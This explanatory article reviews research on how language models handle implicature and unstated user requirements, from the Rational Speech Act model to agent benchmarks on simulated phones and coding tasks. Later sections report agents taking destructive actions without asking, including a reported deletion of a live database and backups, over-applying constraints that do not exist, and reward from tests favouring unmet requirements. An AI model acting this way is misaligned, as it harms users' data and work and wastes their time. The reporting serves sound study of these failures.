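### Calculating what "some" implies

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model turns Grice's reasoning into arithmetic. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, present it as three equations, one for a listener who takes words literally, one for a speaker who anticipates that listener, and one for a listener who reasons about that speaker:

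Literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) · ⟦u⟧(s)

Speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α · (log L₀(s | u) − C(u)))

Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u | s)

The symbols are as follows:

- s is a possible state of the world, and u is something the speaker could say.
- P(s) is how probable the listener thought s was beforehand.
- ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true in state s and 0 if it is false.
- C(u) is the effort of saying u.
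- α measures how strongly the speaker prefers the most useful option.
- ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each value by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a teacher can say either "some students passed" or "all students passed", and the two possible states are equally likely. We set α to 1 and ignore effort.

| | Some but not all passed | All passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal listener's belief after "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
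| Literal listener's belief after "all" | 0 | 1 |
| Probability that the speaker says "some" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Probability that the speaker says "all" | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief after "some" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

"Some" is literally true in both states, so it tells the literal listener nothing. If all the students passed, "all" would give that listener a belief of 1 in the right state and "some" only 1/2, so the speaker is twice as likely to choose "all". If only some passed, "some" is the only true option. The pragmatic listener therefore reasons that a teacher who says "some" is three times as likely to be in the first state, and the belief in "some but not all" rises from 1/2 to

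(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4

The inference gets stronger with a more determined speaker, reaching 17/18 at α = 4. Prior beliefs also matter. If the pragmatic listener was already 90% sure that everyone passed, and the literal listener is unchanged, hearing "some" raises the pragmatic listener's belief in "not all" only from 1/10 to 1/4. Scontras and colleagues note that a listener can therefore draw the implicature and still think it is probably false.

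The speaker's equation includes three of Grice's four groups of maxims. A false sentence gets a probability of zero (Quality), a more informative one gets a higher probability (Quantity), and one that takes more effort to produce gets a lower probability (Manner). The theorem about inferring entailment from sentence probabilities also assumed this kind of speaker. The equation has no separate factor for the fourth group, Relation, because which states matter is fixed in advance in the basic model. Extensions of the model let the listener infer what question the speaker is addressing.

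The basic model cannot account for irony. The literal listener assigns zero probability to states in which a sentence is false, so the speaker never uses the sentence in those states, and the pragmatic listener can never infer them. *(RSA)^2* (2025) proves that this holds for every reading incompatible with the literal meaning. In the paper's own version of the model, the listener also considers which rhetorical strategy the speaker is using, such as irony or exaggeration.

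### What the calculation needs beyond word vectors

The listener first has to know that the speaker could have said "all", and similarity between word vectors can help with this. But the listener also has to know that "all students passed" rules out a possibility that "some students passed" leaves open. Cosine similarity doesn't capture this difference in truth conditions.

Finally, the listener needs a model of the speaker. If the teacher has marked only half of the papers, "some students passed" suggests that the teacher doesn't know about the rest. The listener can learn only from the situation how many papers the teacher has marked.

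A language model might work out what a speaker implies, but it could also pass a test of this ability without doing so. One item in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) has a speaker say that some places "nail them for tax", which implies that not all places do. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got every item of this kind right even when the researchers removed the speaker's words and the context, because "not all places do this" is a safe guess from general knowledge. A perfect score on such items is therefore weak evidence that a model has interpreted the speaker's words.

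### From written scenarios to television dialogue

Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for later tests. Laura Ruis and colleagues gave models a question and an indirect reply and asked whether the reply meant yes or no. Jennifer Hu and colleagues compared models with people on multiple-choice questions about irony, metaphor, humor and other phenomena. Large models generally did well on such tests, but in Hu's study they trailed people most on humor, irony and flouted conversational maxims.

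Cao, Korhonen and Liu (November 2026), in *PILAPS*, built on both papers with 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. In each language, 165 items are short scenarios written for testing, 718 are indirect replies that mean yes or no, and 60 use longer dialogue from a television comedy, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. They tested eight models, and the table gives average accuracy for five of them. The dialogue columns combine the television items with the yes-or-no replies.

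| | English scenarios | English dialogue | Chinese scenarios | Chinese dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 86% | 95% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88% | 69% | 89% | 80% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80% | 56% | 82% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 47% | 66% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57% | 40% | 38% | 34% |

Every model did worse on television dialogue than on written scenarios about the same phenomena. On average, the Chinese companies' models scored slightly higher in Chinese than in English, while the other models scored about ten points lower in Chinese.

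Ten native speakers of each language also answered the television items. In English they got 66% right on humor, 85% on irony and 79% on flouted maxims. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 78%, 95% and 87%, and Llama 3.3 70B got 27%, 48% and 47%. In Chinese, Gemini beat the native speakers on humor and irony and scored one point lower on maxims. Its lead was largest on humor in both languages. The right answer to a humor item is the script's own punch line, which a model may have seen in training even though Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names. Memorization can't easily explain Gemini's results on irony and maxims, because Cao and colleagues wrote those answer options themselves.

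### What kind of mistakes models make

Cao and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into four types. Applied to the remark about the restaurant's chairs, they would look something like this:

| Type of error | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Literal | The friend thinks the restaurant is good because of its chairs. |
| Wrong inference | The friend is hinting that the restaurant is too expensive. |
| Association | The friend works for a furniture company. |
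| Unrelated | The friend missed the train. |

In the written scenarios, 79% of the models' errors in English and 66% in Chinese were literal. On television dialogue, literal errors made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's in every comparison, though the difference varied a lot. For flouted maxims in English, the share was 65% for models and 60% for people, and for irony in Chinese it was 76% and 15%. The model percentages pool errors from all eight models, and most of those errors come from the weaker ones.

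Asking a model to reason step by step before answering had mixed effects and slightly raised the share of literal errors. Asking it to consider the speaker's thoughts and intentions lowered that share. This kind of prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's average in English from 67% to 71%, but reduced Gemini's from 93% to 92%. Fewer literal errors didn't always mean more correct answers, because models often chose another wrong interpretation.

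Cao and colleagues disabled or minimized the models' built-in reasoning to keep it from interfering with these prompts. The results therefore don't show how well the same models do when they can think at length before answering.

### Phone calls

Television writers usually give the audience enough clues to get the joke, but people talking on the phone have no audience that needs such clues. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues compared 50 implicatures from recorded phone conversations with more familiar kinds, testing models up to GPT-5.4 Thinking in July 2026.

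| | People | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Some* suggesting "not all" | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Unstated conclusions in news articles | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Two-line exchanges written for tests | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Phone conversations | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

Llama 3.3 was the only leading model to do better than chance on the phone conversations. In one example, a speaker mentions being close to the golf course, and the implied belief is that the family plays golf near home.

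The scoring may exaggerate the gap. Models had to label the implied belief "True" or "False". People rated how likely it was on a seven-point scale, and an item counted as correct if its ratings were above the raters' own averages. Half of the items each person saw included a follow-up that withdrew the implicature, which lowered those averages. A middling rating could therefore help the golf item count as correct, while a model might have answered "False" because the belief was likely but unproven.

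Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested those follow-ups on the models. For example, the golf speaker adds that the house is unfortunately taking up time. To pass, a model had to accept the implied belief at first and then become less confident in it. On the phone conversations, the best model, Qwen3 32B Thinking, passed 40% of the time, compared with 72% for people. GPT-5.4 scored 32% on this test but 96% at leaving its judgment unchanged after an irrelevant remark. The researchers conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than changing them. But a model that misses an implicature automatically fails the first test and can still pass the second by missing it again.

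### Is a literal answer wrong?

The conditional sentence "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you 50 dollars" suggests that there will be no money if the lawn stays unmown, though this doesn't follow logically. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" has no similar implication, because the pizza is there whether or not anyone is hungry. Linguists call sentences like the second one biscuit conditionals.

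In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) compared 313 people with 25 models on both kinds in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. They tested the models in October and November 2025. In one item, Mary said that Paul would get 50 euros if he mowed the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. The expected answer to whether Paul got the money, based on what Mary says, is no. In a pizza item, John is not hungry, and the expected answer to whether there is pizza in the oven is yes.

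| | Expected answer on promises such as the lawn | Expected answer on biscuit conditionals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | over 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% |
| Falcon 7B | 6% | 47% |

In the researchers' statistical analysis, models' odds of giving the expected answer were about 33 times lower than people's across both kinds. Models and people did equally well on control items that stated whether the second half of the conditional was true.

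Most of the models followed one of two fixed strategies. Eight, including Llama 3.3, always read *if* as "only if". That reading gives the right answer about the lawn but wrongly implies that there is no pizza when John isn't hungry, so Llama's 97% is not good evidence that it inferred what Mary meant. Another twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept to the logical meaning. Training for reasoning made no significant difference.

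Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong about nearly everything, which gives a clue to how those twelve models were answering. A model that always answered "no" would be right about the lawn, and one that always answered "yes" would be right about the pizza, so Gemini probably often answered that Mary's words don't settle the matter. That answer is logically correct, because Paul might have earned 50 euros another way, such as by cooking dinner. Even people failed to give the expected answer on biscuit conditionals 43% of the time.

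A literal answer is therefore defensible when the question is what follows from someone's words, and "based on what Mary says" can easily be read that way, but it is wrong when the question is what Mary meant. Her promise doesn't exclude giving Paul the money if he hasn't touched the lawn, but she wouldn't accept that as a reason to give it to him. Models can reasonably be criticized for failing to identify which question a person is asking, but Morosi and colleagues' wording leaves some doubt about which one they meant.

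### Giving hints as well as taking them

*On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an open-ended task based on the party game Wavelength, rather than a multiple-choice test that supplies the possible interpretations. The speaker sees a scale, such as hot (0) to cold (100), and a target number, then gives a clue of a few words. The listener guesses the number. For a target of 70, one person gave the clue "early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76.

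As listeners, the largest models were nearly as accurate as people, even without reasoning first, but they were weaker as speakers. The table shows the average distance between people's guesses and the target for clues from each source.

| Source of the clue | Average error in points |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B, answering directly | 15.5 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning first | 14.2 |
| Qwen3 32B, answering directly, with RSA | 11.9 |
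| Qwen3 32B, reasoning first, with RSA | 11.6 |
| People | 9.0 |

In the RSA versions, the model proposes 32 clues, estimates how likely a listener is to guess the target from each, and favors the clues with the highest estimates. This improves the clues considerably, so the model had enough information to judge them but didn't fully use it when producing a single clue directly. For a target of 60 on the scale from short to long, for example, it offered "jeans" without RSA, which people placed at 84. With RSA it offered "novella", which they placed at 49.

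When Qwen3 played the listener, its best RSA clues led to errors of 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for human clues, which suggests that models are good at giving clues that models understand. The task also left out a large part of the original game, because each exchange lasted only one turn and players couldn't learn from each other's mistakes.

### Missing knowledge or a taste for literal answers?

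A model that gives a literal answer might not represent the implied meaning, or it might represent that meaning but have learned during training to base its answers on what the words strictly guarantee. The best evidence for the second explanation comes from experiments that Kou and colleagues published in October 2026.

Researchers asked models, for example, whether someone who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. Then they let the same models think before answering. In 30 of 40 open models, thinking made the answers significantly more literal for *some*, for *or*, or for both words. In Qwen3 32B, the share of answers that included the implicature fell by 51 percentage points for *some* and 46 for *or*. In GPT-5, the share fell by 21 points for *some* and 19 for *or* between the lowest and highest reasoning settings.

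The researchers also stopped the model's reasoning partway and made it answer immediately. Qwen3 8B accepted the implicature of *some* 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens, and 1% after its full reasoning. In about two thirds of cases, it accepted the implicature at some early point but rejected it in the final answer. Those models can evidently produce the ordinary reading, but then reject it as they continue reasoning.

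Training can create a preference for literal readings. The base version of OLMo 3, which had only learned to predict text, accepted the implicature of *some* 76% of the time. After developers fine-tuned it on examples of step-by-step reasoning, the rate fell to 40%. Tülu 3's rate fell from 46% to 14% when developers trained it on preferences between answers. Reasoning can also have the opposite effect. A small Qwen model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning went from 41% to 86%, and thinking made DeepSeek-V4 less literal. Whether thinking made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more or less literal depended on the answer format.

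Some of the early answers may not depend on the speaker's words, since "not all boys play" is a safe guess even without them. But a lack of knowledge can't explain why a model gives an answer and then abandons it.

A preference for literal answers doesn't explain everything either. In the same experiments, thinking helped with implicatures that depend on the conversation, raising Qwen3 8B's accuracy on one set of indirect answers by 17.5 points. If the model had just preferred literal readings, more thinking should have hurt here too. The model seems to have had the necessary information but needed extra steps to combine it. When Cao and colleagues' prompts steered models away from literal answers, many of the errors just changed type, which suggests that the weaker models often had no correct interpretation to give.

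Recognizing an implied request also doesn't guarantee a good response to it. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, wrote 30 messages that a user might send to a chatbot, such as a complaint about a slow laptop that is meant as a request for help. Asked whether each message sought information, sought guidance or expressed a feeling, GPT-4o chose the same category as most people for 26 of them. GPT-4o and four older or smaller models then replied to the messages, with or without a short description of what the user was after. People rated the replies with the description as more relevant and of higher quality, even though GPT-4o could have worked out most of the descriptions by itself. The benefit did not differ significantly between models.

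## Can language models meet requirements that users leave unstated?

A user asks an AI assistant on an iPhone to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. In stereo, each earbud plays a different channel, so the assistant also has to turn on mono audio, which sends the full sound to both. The phone's volume balance is set far to the right, so unless the assistant centers it, one listener will hear the podcast much more quietly. Unlike a speaker using an implicature, the user isn't hinting at these requirements and may not know that the settings exist.

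The scenario comes from *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, February 2026), a test of agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a phone's settings). One successful agent connected the AirPods, read the audio settings, turned on mono audio, centered the balance and restarted the podcast, which pauses when the mono setting changes. Eleven models turned on mono audio 89% of the time but centered the balance only 11% of the time.

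### Requests on a simulated iPhone

The test has 205 scenarios in four categories.

| Category | Scenarios | Example of a request | What the user also expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb (during a medical appointment) | Emergency contacts can still get through |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Active projects and files without backups stay |
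| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward a project's emails to a new vendor | Internal comments about pricing stay private |
| Accessibility | 33 | Set up video calling (for a user with impaired vision) | Larger text, high contrast and voice guidance |

Claude Opus 4.5 simulated the phone by following written rules that the agents could not see. GPT-5.2 then checked each result against a list of typically three to five criteria. These are the results for six of the 16 models:

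| | Scenarios with every criterion met | Average share of criteria met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.2% | 43.4% |

GPT-5 did better than the newer GPT-5.2. Letting models think for longer made little difference. Across the six models that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested this way, the share of fully successful scenarios changed by between −3.4 and +1.5 percentage points.

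They also examined 156 attempts in which the agent met only some of the criteria even though it could have found out what it needed. Many agents acted without first exploring their environment. When a user wanted captions during a lecture, most agents turned them on in the iPhone's settings, but the sound was playing through an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. Others turned on a feature and ignored the settings it depends on, as with the AirPods. Agents also made lasting changes to meet temporary needs. For example, they reduced on-screen motion for a video-editing session and made no plan to restore it afterward.

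These scores don't show how often agents fail at ordinary requests, because the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less on it and at least one other passed it completely. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions. Two experts had to agree with the researchers' decisions about what users expect, but some of those decisions are debatable. In one scenario, the phone's language is Kenyan Swahili, which live captions don't support, and the agent is supposed to choose British English. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter concede that this may test knowledge of iPhones more than reasoning about what people want.

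### What users ask for afterwards

Follow-up messages provide more direct evidence of what users wanted. If someone asks for a packing list and then writes "but I only have hand luggage", the second message reveals an expectation that the first left out. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used follow-up messages to build a test called ExpectBench. They extracted 34,876 such expectations from 12,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, an average of 2.91 per conversation.

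Six models answered the users' opening messages, and GPT-4o rated how well each answer met each expectation, from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's own answers scored highest, averaging 2.72, while five smaller open models averaged between 2.00 and 2.69. Although GPT-4o was rating its own answers as well as the others, its ratings closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 283 expectations. In a separate test, the models had to predict a user's expectations from the opening message alone. Even with ten guesses per message, the best model predicted only about 40% of the expectations.

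Li and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly because they don't understand what users value. The low scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the researchers left out satisfied users by keeping only conversations in which the user asked for something more. A follow-up can also express a new wish, or a fact that the model had no way of knowing, such as the hand luggage. A person who saw only the opening message would probably miss many of these expectations too. The models are also old, and all except GPT-4o are small.

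### Inferring the need before answering

The same researchers developed LENS, which gives a model a summary of the user's likely expectations as vectors. One language model, the observer, reads the user's message q and produces internal vectors. A small network, the projector, converts these into vectors h that a second language model can take in along with the message. Only the projector learns. Its training minimizes

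L = −log p(E | h, q)

where E is the list of expectations that the user later expressed, and p is the probability that the second model gives to that list. L is therefore the surprisal of the whole list. Once the projector has learned vectors that make users' expectations easier to predict, the second model receives such vectors when it answers new messages.

LENS raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 2.17 to 2.37 and that of Mistral 7B from 2.39 to 2.50. The observer receives only the user's message, so the vectors can't contain anything new about that user. Presumably the projector learns which expectations tend to go with which kinds of request. Fine-tuning the same models on GPT-4o answers written to meet the expectations, a more ordinary method, did almost as well, with scores of 2.33 and 2.44.

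Other needs depend on facts about the situation that the agent has to look up. In a simulated town that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built for *AURA*, a user who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether she is free to talk. Before answering, the system estimates from 0 to 1 how far a literal answer would fall short of what the user wants, and this estimate limits how many facts it may look up. For this question, the estimate was 0.6, which allowed three lookups, but the system stopped after two because it had found that she was busy.

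On 100 such questions, AURA, using GPT-4o mini, scored 0.804 out of 1 for addressing the hidden need. A system that decided what to look up as it went along scored 0.733, and one that looked nothing up scored 0.223. A simpler version of AURA, which kept the limit on lookups but did not use the model's suggestions about which facts to check, scored higher, at 0.827. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from recognizing that a literal answer was not enough.

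Eight human raters were less impressed. They saw no clear advantage for AURA over the system that looked things up as it went along, and they rated AURA's answers, which were nearly twice as long, lower for factual accuracy. GPT-4o mini also judged the main comparison, and the researchers had written the hidden needs themselves.

### Requirements that the user doesn't know about

An online store's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The store's logs show that most of these payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge many customers twice. The owner surely wants each order charged once, but doesn't know that the request puts this at risk.

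*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of models from summer 2026. The test has 40 programming tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent can work out by reading the project's files or running the project. The user's instructions cover at most two of the five, and in 39% of the tasks they cover none. The table shows how often an agent met all five.

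| | Full instructions | Partial instructions, first attempt | Partial instructions, within four attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8% | 4.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |

Between attempts, a simulated user reported one problem with the delivered work, such as a double charge. Agents often fixed the reported problem but not its cause. The eight leading models failed to fix 40% of the reported problems in either of the next two attempts. In 84% of those cases, the same model met the requirement behind the problem when the full instructions stated it. The models could evidently do the work but had trouble inferring the general rule from a symptom.

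The agents' prompts also affected the results. The table shows results for agents told to treat the user's instructions as evidence of what the project needs. Agents told to treat the instructions as complete met 16 to 34 percentage points fewer of the individual requirements on the first attempt. Writing a plan before starting did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tested, because agents that did so often stopped investigating too early.

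Liu and colleagues designed these tasks to leave out most of the requirements, so the drop is larger than one would expect in everyday work. But incomplete instructions are common in practice. In 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary.

### Four causes of failure

An agent that leaves the audio balance off-center may not know that people sharing earbuds generally expect equal volume. It may also know this but never check the setting, see the setting but give it too little weight, or conclude that the balance needs fixing and then not fix it. Only the first failure is plainly a problem with how the model represents meaning. The others concern how the agent uses what it already knows.

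Missing norms probably explain some failures. In one iPhone scenario, agents had to share a youth team's roster with a tournament organizer, and they included the children's home addresses. They may not have learned that people expect to share as little as possible about children. But models can name many unstated requirements when that is their task. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 transcripts of 12 interviews at a cybersecurity company and a description of the company's software tools. The model had to suggest software that would help the staff but that nobody had asked for. On average, two of the company's experts considered 75% of its suggestions useful. A useful suggestion isn't necessarily something the staff expected, so this is only indirect evidence about norms. (The researchers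 also named their method LENS, but it is unrelated to the one above.)

Failing to look things up is easier to identify, because the agent's record shows which settings and files it opened. In the iPhone scenarios with sound playing on another device, agents failed 73% of the time to check where it was playing. Such an agent may be able to judge correctly that it should look. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares whether models judge that a task needs an outside tool with whether they then use one. In one set of tasks, all of which needed a tool, the standard version of Qwen3 235B often judged correctly that it needed one but didn't use it. This was more common than the reverse by 43 percentage points. In the version that reasons before answering, the difference was 2 points.

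The best evidence about weighing comes from a question that spread on social media in February 2026, about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Most models said to walk, although the car has to be there. *BrainBench* (2026) attributes such errors to a failure to activate knowledge in context, since the models know that washing a car requires the car. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how seven open models weighed this fact against the distance. They calculated the score

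s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

for distances d from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. A positive score favors walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. Instead, the two curves had nearly the same shape in every model:

s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

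The constant δ was between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. The need for the car shifted the decision toward driving, but a short distance could outweigh it. Six of the seven models did not switch to driving until the distance reached somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but mostly because it favored walking only weakly to begin with. Its score for a coffee shop 10 meters away was only 0.9, so a δ of −2.5 was enough to make the score negative.

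Agents can also fail to act on decisive evidence they already have. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts at their tasks. In 21, the agent ran the project and the output showed the error, but none of its four submissions fixed it. In another 25, the agent followed a rule it made up instead of the one in the project's documents. Only 5 failed mainly because the agent never ran the decisive test. Another 24 attempts broke down, for instance because the agent kept repeating the same step, and most of those were by small models.

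*TestJack* (2026) suggests that training could encourage agents to leave unstated requirements unmet. If an agent earns its reward by passing tests, it gets no credit for meeting a requirement that the tests don't cover, and many agents are also instructed to change as little as possible. This explanation is plausible, but it isn't an experimental result. It is hard to tell from an agent's actions alone whether it overlooked the evidence, underrated it or didn't bother to act on it. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test in which agents run a simulated business, helps to separate ignorance from inaction by comparing each agent with an ideal decision-maker that has only the information available to the agent. A comparison with a decision-maker that knows everything would penalize the agent for not knowing facts it had no way to learn.

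### Requirements that don't apply

A model that always recommends driving would pass the car-wash test without accounting for the car. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change removes the hidden constraint. In one pair, they replaced a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. The table shows how often ten models' answers followed the constraint, with four models as examples.

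| | When the constraint applies | When it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

All ten models more often applied a nonexistent constraint than missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the questions with a real constraint and fourth on both kinds combined. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions. When an object had to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash, models followed the constraint only 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other kinds.

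Telling models to be more careful hardly helped. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations made a model significantly better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Having GPT-5.4 list the necessary conditions first made it about 5 points more likely to apply a constraint that wasn't there and no better at detecting real ones.

The other tests have this problem too. Every scenario in *Implicit Intelligence* contains an unstated requirement, so an agent that took every possible precaution could score well and still annoy its users when their requests have no such requirement.

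### Guessing or asking

A wrong guess can do more harm than a literal answer. In 2026, an agent at PocketOS reportedly deleted the company's live database and backups while working on a test system. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, based 69 tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project, on documented incidents and known tool behavior. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action and its target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini or DeepSeek V4 and could act without approval.

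When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 56% to 68% of cases, depending on the agent. The clarity of the target mattered most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 68% of actions were correct and safe, compared with 9% when the description fitted several candidates equally well. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect shared or live systems (64.0% of cases) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

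A simple rule shows what is wrong with this. If p is the probability that the agent's guess is right, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of interrupting the user, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) L > c

Suppose an agent is 90% sure which file the user wants to delete, and answering a question would take the user one minute. If restoring a wrongly deleted file takes 5 minutes, the expected loss from guessing is half a minute, so the agent should go ahead. If a mistake would destroy 1,000 minutes of work, the expected loss is 100 minutes, and the agent should ask. The agents in this experiment asked more often when the target was unclear, which makes a correct guess less likely, but they hardly responded to the size of the possible loss. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target, unlike danger alone, gives an agent a specific question to ask.

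How often agents ask also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user a question in 32% of runs with OpenAI's harness and in 11% with another. DeepSeek V4 asked in fewer than 2% of its runs.

Agents are especially unlikely to ask about rules that nobody has mentioned. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed different kinds of information from 48 tasks and tested five models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, in four harnesses. An agent succeeded only if it completed the task and obeyed all the original restrictions, including those removed from its instructions. The last column gives the estimated success rate if users had answered the agents' questions.

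| What was missing | Completed the task | Obeyed the restrictions | Succeeded | Succeeded, with answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

For the estimate, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with that agent's average on the fully specified task. An agent that doesn't know the goal often gets stuck and asks, but one that doesn't know the restrictions can finish without noticing that anything is missing. The 4.7% doesn't measure only bad judgment, because nobody can guess every rule. But some of the restrictions protected login credentials, which a cautious agent might have avoided without being told.

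Asking helps only if the user knows the answer. In the real programming sessions that Liu and colleagues studied, agents could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project, and the rest had to come from the user. The store owner couldn't have told the agent that the timed-out payments had gone through, but the agent could have learned this from the logs.
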